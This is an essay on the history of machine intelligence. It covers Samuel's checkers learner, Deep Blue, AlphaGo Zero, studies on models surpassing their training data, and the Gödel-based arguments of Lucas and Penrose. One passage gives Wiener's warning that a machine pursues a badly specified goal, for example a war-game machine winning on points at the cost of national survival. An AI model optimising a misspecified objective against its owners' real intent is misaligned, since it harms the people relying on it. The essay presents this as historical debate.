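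According to Schaeffer, Samuel's program played four games each against the world champion, Walter Hellman, and his challenger, Derek Oldbury, in 1966, and lost all eight. Samuel (1967), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, instead describes a 1965 match with Hellman in which the program lost four games by mail but drew one hurried game across the board. On either account, the program was no match for the best players, but many people came to believe that computers had mastered checkers. When Schaeffer asked a Canadian funding official in 1992 why his agency had turned down a proposal on the game, the official asked whether Samuel hadn't solved it thirty years before. Schaeffer's team solved checkers in 2007, proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

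In his 1967 paper, Samuel explained why the program stopped improving. Adjusting the weights helped quickly at first, but the program soon reached a plateau, which he blamed on the list of terms that people had written for it. He had consulted some of the world's best players, but most could not put what they knew into words. He had made the search far more efficient by skipping lines of play that one side would never allow. Under ideal conditions, the program could search as deeply in five minutes as it previously had in more than a thousand hours. But he had made no progress in getting it to invent its own terms. Lovelace's objection therefore fits one part of the program quite well, because the program could find better weights than Samuel knew, but only for considerations he had thought of or borrowed.

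### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Samuel's program was also the main evidence in a dispute about whether machines could become dangerous. In his Science article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". Learning programs for checkers, he wrote, became clearly better than their programmers after 10 to 20 hours. Samuel's paper gave 8 or 10 hours, and Wiener did not explain the difference. He added that people who had played against these programs found them original in both their tactics and how they weighted their strategy.

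Wiener thought such machines were dangerous as well as effective, for two reasons. First, a machine may work so fast that it finishes before anyone understands what it is doing. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum production may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Second, a machine pursues the goal it was given, even if its owners described that goal badly. Wiener expected armies to train machines for nuclear war on war games, because they could not train them on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener wrote that people should be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

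Samuel replied in the same journal that September (extracts appear in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He wrote that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

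Samuel and Wiener agreed on what had happened. Samuel had written the rules by which his checkers program learned, but he had not chosen the weights it ended up with, and it had learned to beat him. They disagreed about the words "put in", which Samuel applied to whatever follows from the instructions and Wiener only to what the programmer had foreseen.

Wiener came close to admitting this in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He agreed that the designer had built in the machine's unexpected intelligence "in one sense". But if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, he should have beaten it easily, and instead it beat him rather consistently for a considerable period. It did so only because Samuel was no expert, and after some instruction and practice he was able to win again. Wiener likewise said in a U.S. News & World Report interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that the machine had beaten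 its inventor "until he learned a little more about checkers".

Even if Samuel was right that everything in the machine came from its instructions, that would not count against Wiener's claim about ability. The choice he posed between magic and mechanism is also less awkward for his opponents than he supposed, because Turing and Ashby were willing to think of people as a kind of machine.

Samuel also partly missed the point about danger. The bottle factory could ruin its owner without having a will of its own. Samuel's example of give-away checkers is similar, because a programmer who gets one sign wrong will have a machine that gets better and better at losing. Samuel's view implies that the programmer is to blame, but Wiener could agree and still want people to worry about the mistake beforehand.

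Neither Samuel nor Wiener changed his mind. In notes for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern about automation "almost paranoid" and complained that Wiener's followers blamed computers for human failings. Yet in the same notes Samuel expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them. He had argued only that machines would have no purposes of their own, not that they must remain less capable than people.

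### Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero

Wiener wrote in 1960 that some of his friends expected machines to play master chess within 10 to 25 years. They were right, since the program Belle earned the US rank of master in 1983. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built Deep Blue, explained in a 2002 paper how it worked. Its special-purpose chips examined more than a hundred million positions a second and scored them with a formula of about 8,000 terms, many of which the engineers weighted by hand. Grandmasters helped prepare its openings. None of the engineers could have seriously challenged Kasparov at chess, so Deep Blue could clearly do what its makers could not. But it won mostly by calculating far more than any person can, the kind of superiority that Ashby had set aside as too easy.

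Go was a harder test, because it has too many possible moves for such a search, and nobody had written a good scoring formula for it. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its developers had first trained it to imitate strong human players and then had it play against itself, so one could still suspect that its skill ultimately came from humans.

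Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). The program started with the rules and made random moves. For each position, a neural network produced a probability for every possible move and an estimate of who would win. The program used these to guide a search, which usually found better moves than the network did alone. Training then brought the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network made the next search better.

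Samuel's Alpha had corrected its formula by looking ahead in much the same way, but it could only reweight the terms on Samuel's list, a limit he never overcame. DeepMind's researchers removed that limit with AlphaGo Zero, whose network learned without such a list which patterns of stones mattered.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained the same kind of network on the games of human experts. That network predicted experts' moves better, but the network trained only by self-play was beating it within a day, so human examples were a handicap, at least for this program. A more general version, AlphaZero, learned chess in the same way, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) write in *Transcendence* that it far surpassed Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program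 of the time.

People had still written the rules of the game, the learning procedure and the definition of a win, so by Samuel's standard they had put everything in. They had put in very little of the play by Wiener's standard, because they did not know how to play Go that well.

### Can a model outplay the people it copies?

The old objection seems to apply again to language models, because they first learn to predict what people have written. One might expect a program that only imitates people to be no better than the people it imitates.

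Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. Using a public collection of about a billion games that people played online in 2023, they trained separate models on the games of players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500. Each model learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, and was given no board, rules or reward for good moves. They then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish at three of its weaker settings. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

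The models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500, clearly above that of any player whose games they had learned from. The third model did not surpass the players it learned from.

The result depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours the moves it rates most likely. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues proved that, if those players all face the same positions, such a model can't beat the best of them, because its expected score is the average of theirs. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays the most likely move, which amounts to taking a vote among the players.

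Suppose three players face the same three positions, and each blunders in a different one. Each player gets two of the three right, and a model that picks each move as often as the players do also gets two right on average. But in each position, two players find the good move, so a model that always plays the most popular move gets all three right. The vote helps only because the players make different mistakes, and the model would still copy any bad habit that all three shared.

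Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature made little difference in most positions and a large difference in a few. This fits the way weak players lose, by playing reasonably and then blundering. They suggested that the 1,500 model failed because better players differ less from one another, and they measured less variety in those players' moves. They thought that a weak player may be roughly a better player who makes random errors, but that a 1,500 player is not a 2,000 player with random errors added. Another possible explanation is that 1,500 is near the limit of what a model of that size can learn from bare game records, since the two successful models also stopped at about that level.

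A newer chess model shows that good sources aren't enough either. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a model that beat the one from the *Transcendence* study by 163 wins to 7, with 30 draws. Its developers then trained copies further on the moves of fourteen great players, ten of them current. Most of the copies became slightly better at predicting their player's moves, but none became much stronger than the original, whose rating was about 1,890. The model's own capacity seems to have been the limit, since the players it learned from were far stronger.

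A model can surpass its sources through voting, but also in other ways. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model, on short texts by simulated experts about fictional people and places. When each of 100 experts was right about only a fifth of the facts and made random errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly, again by a kind of vote.

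Real people often share the same misconceptions, and a vote will then give the wrong answer. The model could still do well in such cases if experts wrote mostly about what they knew, as lawyers write more about law than other people do. Abreu and colleagues also considered questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who founded a company, and another where that person was born. A model that has learned from both may be able to say where the company's founder was born.

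These experiments refute the claim that a model can be no better than the best person it learned from. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that a model can't go beyond what people know collectively, because every right answer in them came from something people had already played or written, or from a combination of such things. Zhang and colleagues wrote that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could devise.

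### What practice adds to imitation

After a model has learned to imitate text, developers now often train it further with reinforcement learning. They have it attempt problems in mathematics or programming, check the answers automatically, and make whatever led to correct answers more likely. In principle, this could take a model beyond its sources, as self-play did in Go. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) describes it as a contested question whether this training gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably.

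The main evidence for the sceptical view comes from giving the original model more attempts. A 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, as summarised in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), found that the trained model does better when each model has only a few tries at a problem, but the original often catches up when both have many. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a small example, using 29 school arithmetic problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 tries at each problem, the original model solved all 29. But the paper also found that much longer training raised accuracy on its test further, from 30 to 41 per cent, and concluded that it could add modest improvements in reasoning.

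The 29 problems are a weak test of the general claim because the original model was already right in nearly a quarter of its attempts. Using much harder problems and very large numbers of attempts raises a different difficulty, because even Turing's machine that prints every possible statement would eventually print every proof. If intelligence lies in selection, as Ashby thought, training that turns one success in a thousand attempts into regular success has added something important, even if the original model could in some sense already solve the problem.

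*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model learns only from the attempts it makes, which still sets a practical limit, because a model that never solves a problem has no success to learn from. A curriculum of easier problems could help, much as clicking dials helped Ashby's burglar. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites a study called ProRL, which argued that prolonged training let a model solve some problems that the original model failed to solve even after a very large number of attempts.

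*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues instead that the first stage of training, on text, sets the true limit on what a model can do. Even if this is correct, that limit is higher than the best answer anyone has written down, because AI systems have proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, thinks learning from people is the wrong place to start. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, he compares human data to a fossil fuel, which provided a remarkable shortcut, and learning from experience to a renewable fuel. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reports that he and the computer scientist Richard Sutton expect machines to acquire superhuman abilities mainly through experience. Silver has a large stake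 in this view because he founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to try the approach. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, puts the company's value at $5 billion.

AlphaGo Zero is good evidence for Silver's view in Go, where the rules determine who has won and a computer can play millions of games in a few days. Mathematics also has a clear test of success, because a computer can check a formal proof. Wiener wrote in *God and Golem, Inc.* that a game without such a test is like the croquet in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules and winning has no meaning.

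## Gödel's theorem and the claim that mathematicians outdo any machine

A computer can check any formal proof, but the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no single formal system can settle every question in arithmetic. Some mathematicians and philosophers have concluded that a person can always see some truth that a given machine can't prove. Turing called this the mathematical objection. It starts from a theorem, unlike the objections of Jefferson and Polanyi. If it is sound, it applies to digital computers of any size and speed, including those that learn.

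### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further sentences from them. The rules are so exact that a clerk can check a proof without understanding it. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has a sentence it can neither prove nor refute.

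Gödel gave every formula, and every sequence of formulas, a code number. Whether a sequence proves a formula then becomes a question of whether their code numbers stand in a certain relation, much like whether one number divides another. A system whose sentences are all about numbers can therefore express claims about its own proofs.

Gödel also needed a sentence that refers to itself. He could build one from a formula with blanks that means "No number codes a proof of the sentence one gets by writing __ in the blanks of formula number __". If this formula's own code number is 5,000 (real ones are enormous), writing 5,000 in both blanks gives a sentence about the result of writing 5,000 in the blanks of formula 5,000. That result is the sentence itself, so the sentence means that the system has no proof of it. Logicians call it the system's Gödel sentence.

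Suppose the system proved its Gödel sentence. The proof would have a code number, and the system could confirm by calculation that this number codes a proof of the sentence. That contradicts the sentence, so the system would have proved both the sentence and its opposite. A consistent system therefore can't prove its Gödel sentence, and the sentence is true, because no proof of it exists. The system can't refute it either. Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency to prove this half of the theorem, but in 1936 Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is enough for a more elaborate sentence.

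The system can carry out most of this reasoning itself. It can prove that if it is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true. If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove the Gödel sentence, but no consistent system of this kind can prove its own Gödel sentence. So if the system is consistent, it can't prove that it is. This is Gödel's second theorem, and much of the later dispute depends on it.

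In 1950 Turing preferred to use a result of his own, because it is directly about machines. Suppose we ask a machine, A, whether another machine, B, will ever answer "Yes" to anything. An engineer has designed B to work out A's reply to this question and then do the opposite. (B can contain its own description, by much the same trick as von Neumann's self-copying machine.) If A replies "No", B answers "Yes" to everything, and if A replies "Yes", B only ever answers "No", so either reply is wrong. If A never replies, B waits forever and never answers "Yes", so the correct reply was "No", which A failed to give.

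### From formal systems to minds

People drew conclusions about the mind from such results before computers existed. Copeland reports that the American logician Emil Post had formulated a version of the argument by 1921, ten years before Gödel published his theorem. The usual form of the argument requires other premises in addition to the theorem.

| Step | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The statements a machine can produce are the theorems of some formal system. | A general fact about computers |
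| 2. That system includes arithmetic and is consistent. | An assumption about the machine |
| 3. The system's Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can't produce it. | Gödel's theorem |
| 4. A mathematician can see that the sentence is true. | An assumption about people |
| 5. The same goes for every machine, so no machine can do all that a mathematician can. | Follows only if both assumptions hold for every machine that might match a mathematician |

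One can always write out a computer's rules as a formal system, even if the computer sometimes makes mistakes. But the system for a computer that makes mistakes may be inconsistent, and by the usual rules of logic an inconsistent system can prove everything, including its Gödel sentence. The argument also has to assume that people can do more than follow Gödel's proof, because the proof shows only that the sentence is true *if the system is consistent*. To see that the sentence is true, a mathematician must also know that the system is consistent.

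### Turing asks for fair play

Turing attacked the assumption that the machine never makes mistakes. In his 1947 lecture, he considered a machine built to sort the provable formulas of a system from the unprovable ones. Logicians had shown that any such machine must sometimes fail to answer, while a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought to reach a decision eventually. Turing replied that the machine could be made to give an occasional wrong answer instead of none. He pointed out that mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and that we overlook their mistakes and give them another chance but would probably not do the same for a machine. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that the theorems don't limit how intelligent a machine can be if no one claims it is infallible.

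His 1948 report gives the example of the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a schoolboy. The teacher asks for the sum 15 + 18 + 21 + ... + 54, and Gauss at once writes down 483. The list has fourteen numbers, each three more than the last. The first and last add up to 69, as do the second and the second-last, and so on, which makes seven pairs, and 7 × 69 = 483. The teacher might then set several more sums of this kind, followed by 23 + 34 + 45 + ... + 100 + 112 + 122 + ... + 199. These numbers follow a pattern of adding eleven, except that the ninth is 112 instead of 111. If Gauss didn't notice, he would use his short cut and answer 1,887. The correct answer is 1,888, and duller children who added the numbers one by one would probably have got it.

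The example shows that a person can make a mistake because he is clever, but not that intelligence always brings mistakes. Gauss could have checked every gap first, though this would have used up much of the time he saved. Turing came closer to the stronger claim in his 1951 talk, where he called the danger of mistakes "an unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's power to hit on an entirely new method. His only evidence was that the most reliable people seldom find really new methods. But to answer the objection, he needed only the weaker claim that something can be intelligent without being infallible, as every mathematician is.

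Turing's shortest answer, in 1950, was that people had stated "without any sort of proof" that the human intellect has no such limits. He admitted that this didn't quite settle the matter. When machine A gives a definite answer about machine B, we know it is wrong, and we feel superior. Turing thought the feeling was genuine but unimportant, because people often give wrong answers themselves and because each "petty triumph" is over only one machine, while another machine could answer the question about B correctly.

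Turing made a related point in 1951 about machines that give no answer. A machine that looks for a proof of a sentence in the system of *Principia Mathematica* will run forever if the system can neither prove nor disprove that sentence. He compared such a machine to the mathematicians who had worked on Fermat's last theorem for hundreds of years. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994, but in 1951 nobody could tell whether the search for a proof would ever end.

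Copeland suggests that Turing's final answer to the objection was learning. A machine that learns a new method of proof has changed its own instructions, so it has in effect become a different machine, with a different Gödel sentence. This doesn't entirely escape the theorem, because if a fixed rule determines how the machine learns from a fixed course of lessons, one can treat the machine and its lessons as one larger machine with its own Gödel sentence. Letting the machine retract its mistakes doesn't escape the theorem either. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) extends Gödel's results to systems that may withdraw statements, counting only the statements they eventually keep for good.

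Nobody has shown that mathematicians escape incompleteness, so Turing's case doesn't require machines to escape it. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) adds that part of a mathematician's work is choosing which assumptions to start from. People do this fallibly and without exact rules, and nothing in the theorem prevents a machine from doing it the same way.

### Lucas's reply to the mechanists

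Lucas (1961) gave the objection its best-known form in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*. He wrote that almost every mathematical logician he had asked confessed to similar thoughts but wanted to see all the objections answered before committing himself. Lucas set out to answer them.

Lucas reasoned that a machine has finitely many parts and can therefore perform only finitely many kinds of operation. Someone with enough paper could write down its starting assumptions and rules, which together would form a formal system. He argued that any rational being could follow Gödel's argument and see that the system's Gödel sentence is true, but that the machine could never produce it. He called this sentence the machine's "Achilles' heel".

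An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine as a new axiom. Lucas replied that the improved machine would have a new Gödel sentence. The engineer might then program the machine to find and add its own Gödel sentences without end. Lucas replied that some finite rule must still generate the endless list, so a person could take that rule into account and find a Gödel sentence for the new system too.

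Lucas was right about the logic, but he assumed that people can always take the next step. Good, Turing's former colleague, questioned this in *Human and Machine Logic* (1967). After one endless list of additions comes another, then an endless list of endless lists, and so on. To go further, one needs a name for the stage one has reached. These names become increasingly complicated, and no mechanical method supplies all of them. A machine will eventually get stuck, but Good saw no reason to think that a person wouldn't.

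Lucas also answered Turing's remark about petty triumphs. He said his question was whether minds and machines were the same, not which was superior. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist, who believes that minds are machines, goes first and names a particular machine. Lucas then finds something it can't do. The mechanist may offer a better machine, but Lucas can find a fault in that one too. It doesn't matter that another machine could do what the named one can't, because the mechanist has to produce one machine that does everything a mind does.

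Lucas's conclusion is much weaker than people often suppose. He admitted that the question on which the machine fails is "a rather niggling, even trivial, question", and that a machine might do better than a human mind in nearly every other respect. Even if his argument is sound, it shows only that no machine could match the mind in every detail. A machine could still exceed human beings at science, war and most of mathematics.

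The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested a machine that, besides making deductions, would adopt an unproved statement and drop it if it led to a contradiction. One such statement is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lucas objected that the machine might adopt the negation of its own Gödel sentence, which is false but would never lead to a contradiction. To avoid this, he argued, it would need rules for choosing statements, which would make it a formal system again. If it chose at random, it would not convincingly imitate intelligence. But people also choose axioms by fallible judgement, and Lucas gave no reason to think they could never adopt a false one that leads to no contradiction.

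Lucas took the doubt about whether people are consistent more seriously. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him in conversation that human beings might be inconsistent machines, to which the theorem doesn't apply. Lucas joked that women and politicians certainly were inconsistent, then argued that people's contradictions are mistakes rather than policies. When we notice a contradiction, we give up one of the conflicting claims, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. He also considered a machine that hides its contradictions by a rule, such as rejecting the longer of two conflicting proofs. He thought this irrational, because the validity of a form of argument doesn't depend on whether one likes the conclusion.

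This describes well how careful people behave, but it doesn't prove that their beliefs are consistent. Lucas conceded that an inconsistency might lie so deep that nobody had found it, as had happened with early set theory. He replied that we must assume our own consistency for thought to be possible, and that a mind may support this assumption with informal arguments. But an assumption we can't do without may still be false, and an engineer could give a machine the same assumption about some other system.

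The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that, if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle. Lucas did allow that something very complicated, made of valves and relays, might begin to have a mind of its own and answer its Gödel question correctly, but he wrote that it would then "cease to be a machine, within the meaning of the act". By this definition, no machine can match the mind, but engineers may still be able to build something that does, which was what Turing cared about.

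### How would anyone know that the machine is consistent?

Putnam published the main objection to Lucas's argument a year before Lucas published the argument. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) explains that Putnam's target was a similar passage by Ernest Nagel and James Newman, whom Gödel had criticised even earlier. In *Minds and Machines* (1960), Putnam imagined a machine that can prove exactly the mathematical statements he can. Using Gödel's method, he can find the machine's Gödel sentence and prove that *if the machine is consistent*, the sentence is true. But the machine can prove this too. The machine can't prove the sentence itself, and neither can Putnam unless he can prove that the machine is consistent, which he thought unlikely if the machine was very complicated.

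It is often hard to tell whether even a simple system is consistent. One example is ordinary arithmetic with Goldbach's conjecture added as an axiom. If the conjecture is false, some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes, and arithmetic can prove this by checking all the pairs, so the enlarged system is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, the system is consistent. The system's Gödel sentence is true only if the system is consistent, so Lucas could have known in 1961 that the sentence was true only if he had known that Goldbach's conjecture was true, which nobody did at the time.

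Experts can be wrong about whether a system is consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms that he took to be laws of logic. In 1902, while his second volume was at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the axioms led to a contradiction. Anyone who had applied Lucas's argument to Frege's system in 1901 would have declared its Gödel sentence true. The sentence was false, because the system could prove every sentence.

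Computers can also check the part of the reasoning that Gödel proved. In 1986 Natarajan Shankar had a computer check a complete formal proof of the first theorem, and Lawrence Paulson did the same for both theorems in 2013. People devised those proofs, so the checks are not evidence that the computers had insight, but they do show that Gödel's reasoning contains no step that only a human can take.

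C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in the same journal with *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), which called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". Whiteley is usually credited with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, although everyone else can see that it is true and say so. This does not show that Lucas is less intelligent than his readers, and a machine's failure to prove its own Gödel sentence may be no more important.

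### A machine that can't find out which machine it is

Paul Benacerraf, a philosopher at Princeton, examined the argument most closely in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967). He began with the word "prove". A machine, which he named Maud, can't derive her Gödel sentence from her axioms, but Lucas can't derive it from them either. Lucas gives an informal argument instead, and Benacerraf saw nothing in Gödel's theorem to stop Maud from doing the same.

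He then objected to Lucas's game because the mechanist who offers the machines is only human. Lucas would show at most that he can find fault with every machine a person can design and describe to him. There may be machines far too complicated for a person to design and describe, and one of them may be equal to Lucas.

Benacerraf also tried to build the strongest argument he could for Lucas. Suppose that a mathematician can read a machine's program and can prove that she is able to prove everything the machine can. She proves only truths, so she has proved that the machine's theorems are all true and therefore consistent. Suppose also that the machine can prove everything she can. Then it can prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it must be inconsistent. This is a contradiction, so at least one of the suppositions is false.

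Lucas would conclude that the machine can't prove everything the mathematician can. Benacerraf pointed out that she might instead be unable to prove that she can match the machine. She might herself be a machine whose program is too complex for her to discover. If someone handed her a box containing a copy of that program and told her not to look inside, she could watch its output indefinitely without learning its Gödel sentence. Benacerraf concluded that if he is a machine, he can't obey Socrates' command to know himself.

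Lucas (1968), in *Satan stultified*, agreed with Benacerraf that no philosophical conclusion follows from the mathematics alone, and replied that his own argument begins only when a mechanist puts forward a particular machine. But a mechanist doesn't have to put one forward. He can believe that some program produces human mathematics without knowing which, just as a doctor can be sure that an illness has a physical cause before anyone has found it.

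Later work in logic supports Benacerraf. In 2000 Timothy Carlson proved that an idealised mathematician can know without contradiction that he is a machine, as long as he doesn't know which one. Krajewski (2020) gives general results against Lucas's argument. The basic difficulty is deciding which machines to answer. If Lucas answers every machine with its Gödel sentence, he will assert a falsehood whenever a machine is inconsistent. If he answers only the consistent ones, he must be able to tell which they are, which no computer program can do in every case. He would then be assuming from the start that people have a power no machine has.

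### Gödel's either-or

Gödel believed that the mind was more than a machine, but he didn't think he had proved it. He gave his view in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society on 26 December 1951, which, according to *The Ethics of Logic*, was published only in 1995. His "disjunctive conclusion" was that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve, or both.

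Suppose a machine could produce exactly the mathematical truths that people could ever prove. Its Gödel sentence would be true, but the machine couldn't produce it, so people could never prove it. Whether the sentence is true would then be a question about whole numbers with a definite answer that people could never prove. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that such a machine exists.

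Gödel preferred to deny it, because he was confident that human reason could eventually answer every question people could clearly ask. This was a philosophical belief, and mathematicians' failures so far neither support nor refute it, because an unsolved problem may just need more time. He also told the logician Hao Wang that a machine equal to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it by experience, although they could never prove that it was equal to their intuition or that all its theorems were correct. This is close to Benacerraf's conclusion. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) says that Lucas and later Penrose went beyond Gödel by claiming that the mechanist is always wrong.

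### Penrose's two attempts

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argued that mathematicians don't discover truths by following a procedure they could know to be sound, meaning one that never leads to a falsehood. If they knew the procedure was sound, they would also know that its Gödel sentence was true, even though the procedure couldn't produce that sentence.

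Mathematicians might still follow an unsound procedure, or a sound one that they can't know is sound. Penrose thought both unlikely. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) quotes his view that the procedures available to mathematicians "ought all to be knowable". But people regularly use procedures they can't describe, as Polanyi showed with the cyclist. Even a complete description may not show whether a procedure is sound. The engineers who built AlphaGo Zero have every number in its network, yet they can't tell from those numbers whether it will always choose a good move.

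Penrose meant his second argument to avoid this difficulty. Suppose I am a certain machine, F. I trust my own reasoning, so F must be sound, and it remains sound if we add the statement "I am F". The Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is therefore true. I have just worked this out from the assumption that I am F, so the enlarged system ought to be able to prove it too, but by Gödel's theorem it can't. Penrose inferred that I am not F.

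The trouble seems to come from my trust in my own reasoning. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that supposing we can know our own reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction, whether or not we are machines. A simpler puzzle shows how this can happen. Consider the sentence "I will never know that this sentence is true." If I did know it, it would be true, and so I wouldn't know it. So I don't know it, and the sentence is true. But I have now proved it, so apparently I do know it. This reasoning doesn't involve machines, so the contradiction can't show that I am not one. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* reports that the logician Peter Koellner has argued that Penrose's reasoning probably faces problems of this general kind that nobody can resolve.

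Penrose also had to explain how a brain could do what no computer can. He suggested that quantum effects were involved. Computers can simulate ordinary quantum mechanics, though often extremely slowly, so he appealed to a future theory of physics whose results no computer could calculate. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that the brain uses such effects in tiny tubes inside nerve cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the warm brain would destroy the necessary quantum states in less than a trillionth of a second, far too quickly for them to affect a nerve signal. Hameroff disputes the calculation.

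New physics might not help anyway. Turing had already shown in 1938 that his result also applies to "oracle machines", imaginary devices that can answer certain questions no computer can. Copeland argues that the mathematical objection, if it were correct, would therefore also show that the mind is not an oracle machine or any of a very wide range of other machines. Penrose accepted that his argument applied this widely and called the mind "something very mysterious". An argument that excludes almost every possible scientific account of the mind needs very secure premises, and this one depends on people knowing that their own reasoning is sound.

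People still discuss Lucas and Penrose's argument. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) devotes an appendix to it and concludes that engineers would have to create something that goes beyond the limit set by Gödel's theorem. They would need to do so only if someone first showed that people have gone beyond that limit.

### What the theorem means for people and machines

If human beings are machines, Gödel's theorem limits them too. If their mathematics is consistent, there are truths of arithmetic they will never prove, however long they work. Krajewski also accepts that, whatever the mind is, the theorems show that people can't prove their own consistency. Mathematicians seldom notice this limit because they run out of energy, time or ideas much sooner.

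When mathematicians prove something that a particular system can't, it is usually clear how they did it. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved that certain sequences of whole numbers, which at first grow very quickly, always come back down to zero. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that the standard axioms of arithmetic are too weak to prove this. Goodstein's proof used infinite numbers, which those axioms don't cover. A computer given the axioms of set theory can use infinite numbers in the same way. So people can outdo a machine that has only the axioms of arithmetic, but a machine with stronger axioms can too.

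The theorem therefore doesn't rank people and machines by ability. A small program limited to elementary arithmetic has a Gödel sentence, and so does a program that can prove every theorem in every mathematics library. AI systems have now proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove, but this doesn't refute Lucas's argument, because he always allowed that machines might be better than people at almost everything. By the same reasoning, a machine could be better than every mathematician at every problem anyone will ever try to solve and still have a Gödel sentence.

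## Why so many people dismissed the idea

Gödel's theorem persuaded some philosophers and mathematicians, but most people who dismissed thinking machines did not rely on any theorem. In his 1948 report, Turing pointed to catch phrases such as "purely mechanical behaviour" as signs that people had already made up their minds. He attributed the dismissal to pride, religion and experience of simple machines, as well as to Gödel's theorem and the objection that a machine only reflects its creator's intelligence.

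### Pride, religion and simple machines

Turing thought people were unwilling to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. Intellectuals felt this as much as anyone, he wrote, because "they have more to lose". In 1950 he suggested that the feeling was likely to be quite strong among them, since they value thinking more highly than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. The resulting argument, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection, was that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that there can't be any. Hardly anyone put it so openly, but he thought it affected most people who considered the subject. He didn't think the argument was substantial enough to refute, and wrote that its holders needed consolation instead, which they might look for in the transmigration of souls.

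Jefferson, for example, dismissed the idea in his Lister Oration, predicting that the Royal Society would never have to turn its gracious premises into garages to house its new Fellows.

Turing wrote in 1948 that some people objected on religious grounds, seeing any attempt to build intelligent machines as "Promethean irreverence". In 1950 he described the theological objection that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but not to animals or machines. Turing replied that this seriously limits God's power, since God could presumably give an elephant a soul if he saw fit. He added that building a thinking machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than having children does.

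The opposition Turing described was real. In June 1949, after The Times printed his remarks about machines and sonnets, Illtyd Trethowan, a monk at Downside Abbey, wrote to the paper. He hoped responsible scientists would dissociate themselves from the programme. He added that those who believed men were free persons with souls should ask how far the country's rulers shared Turing's opinions.

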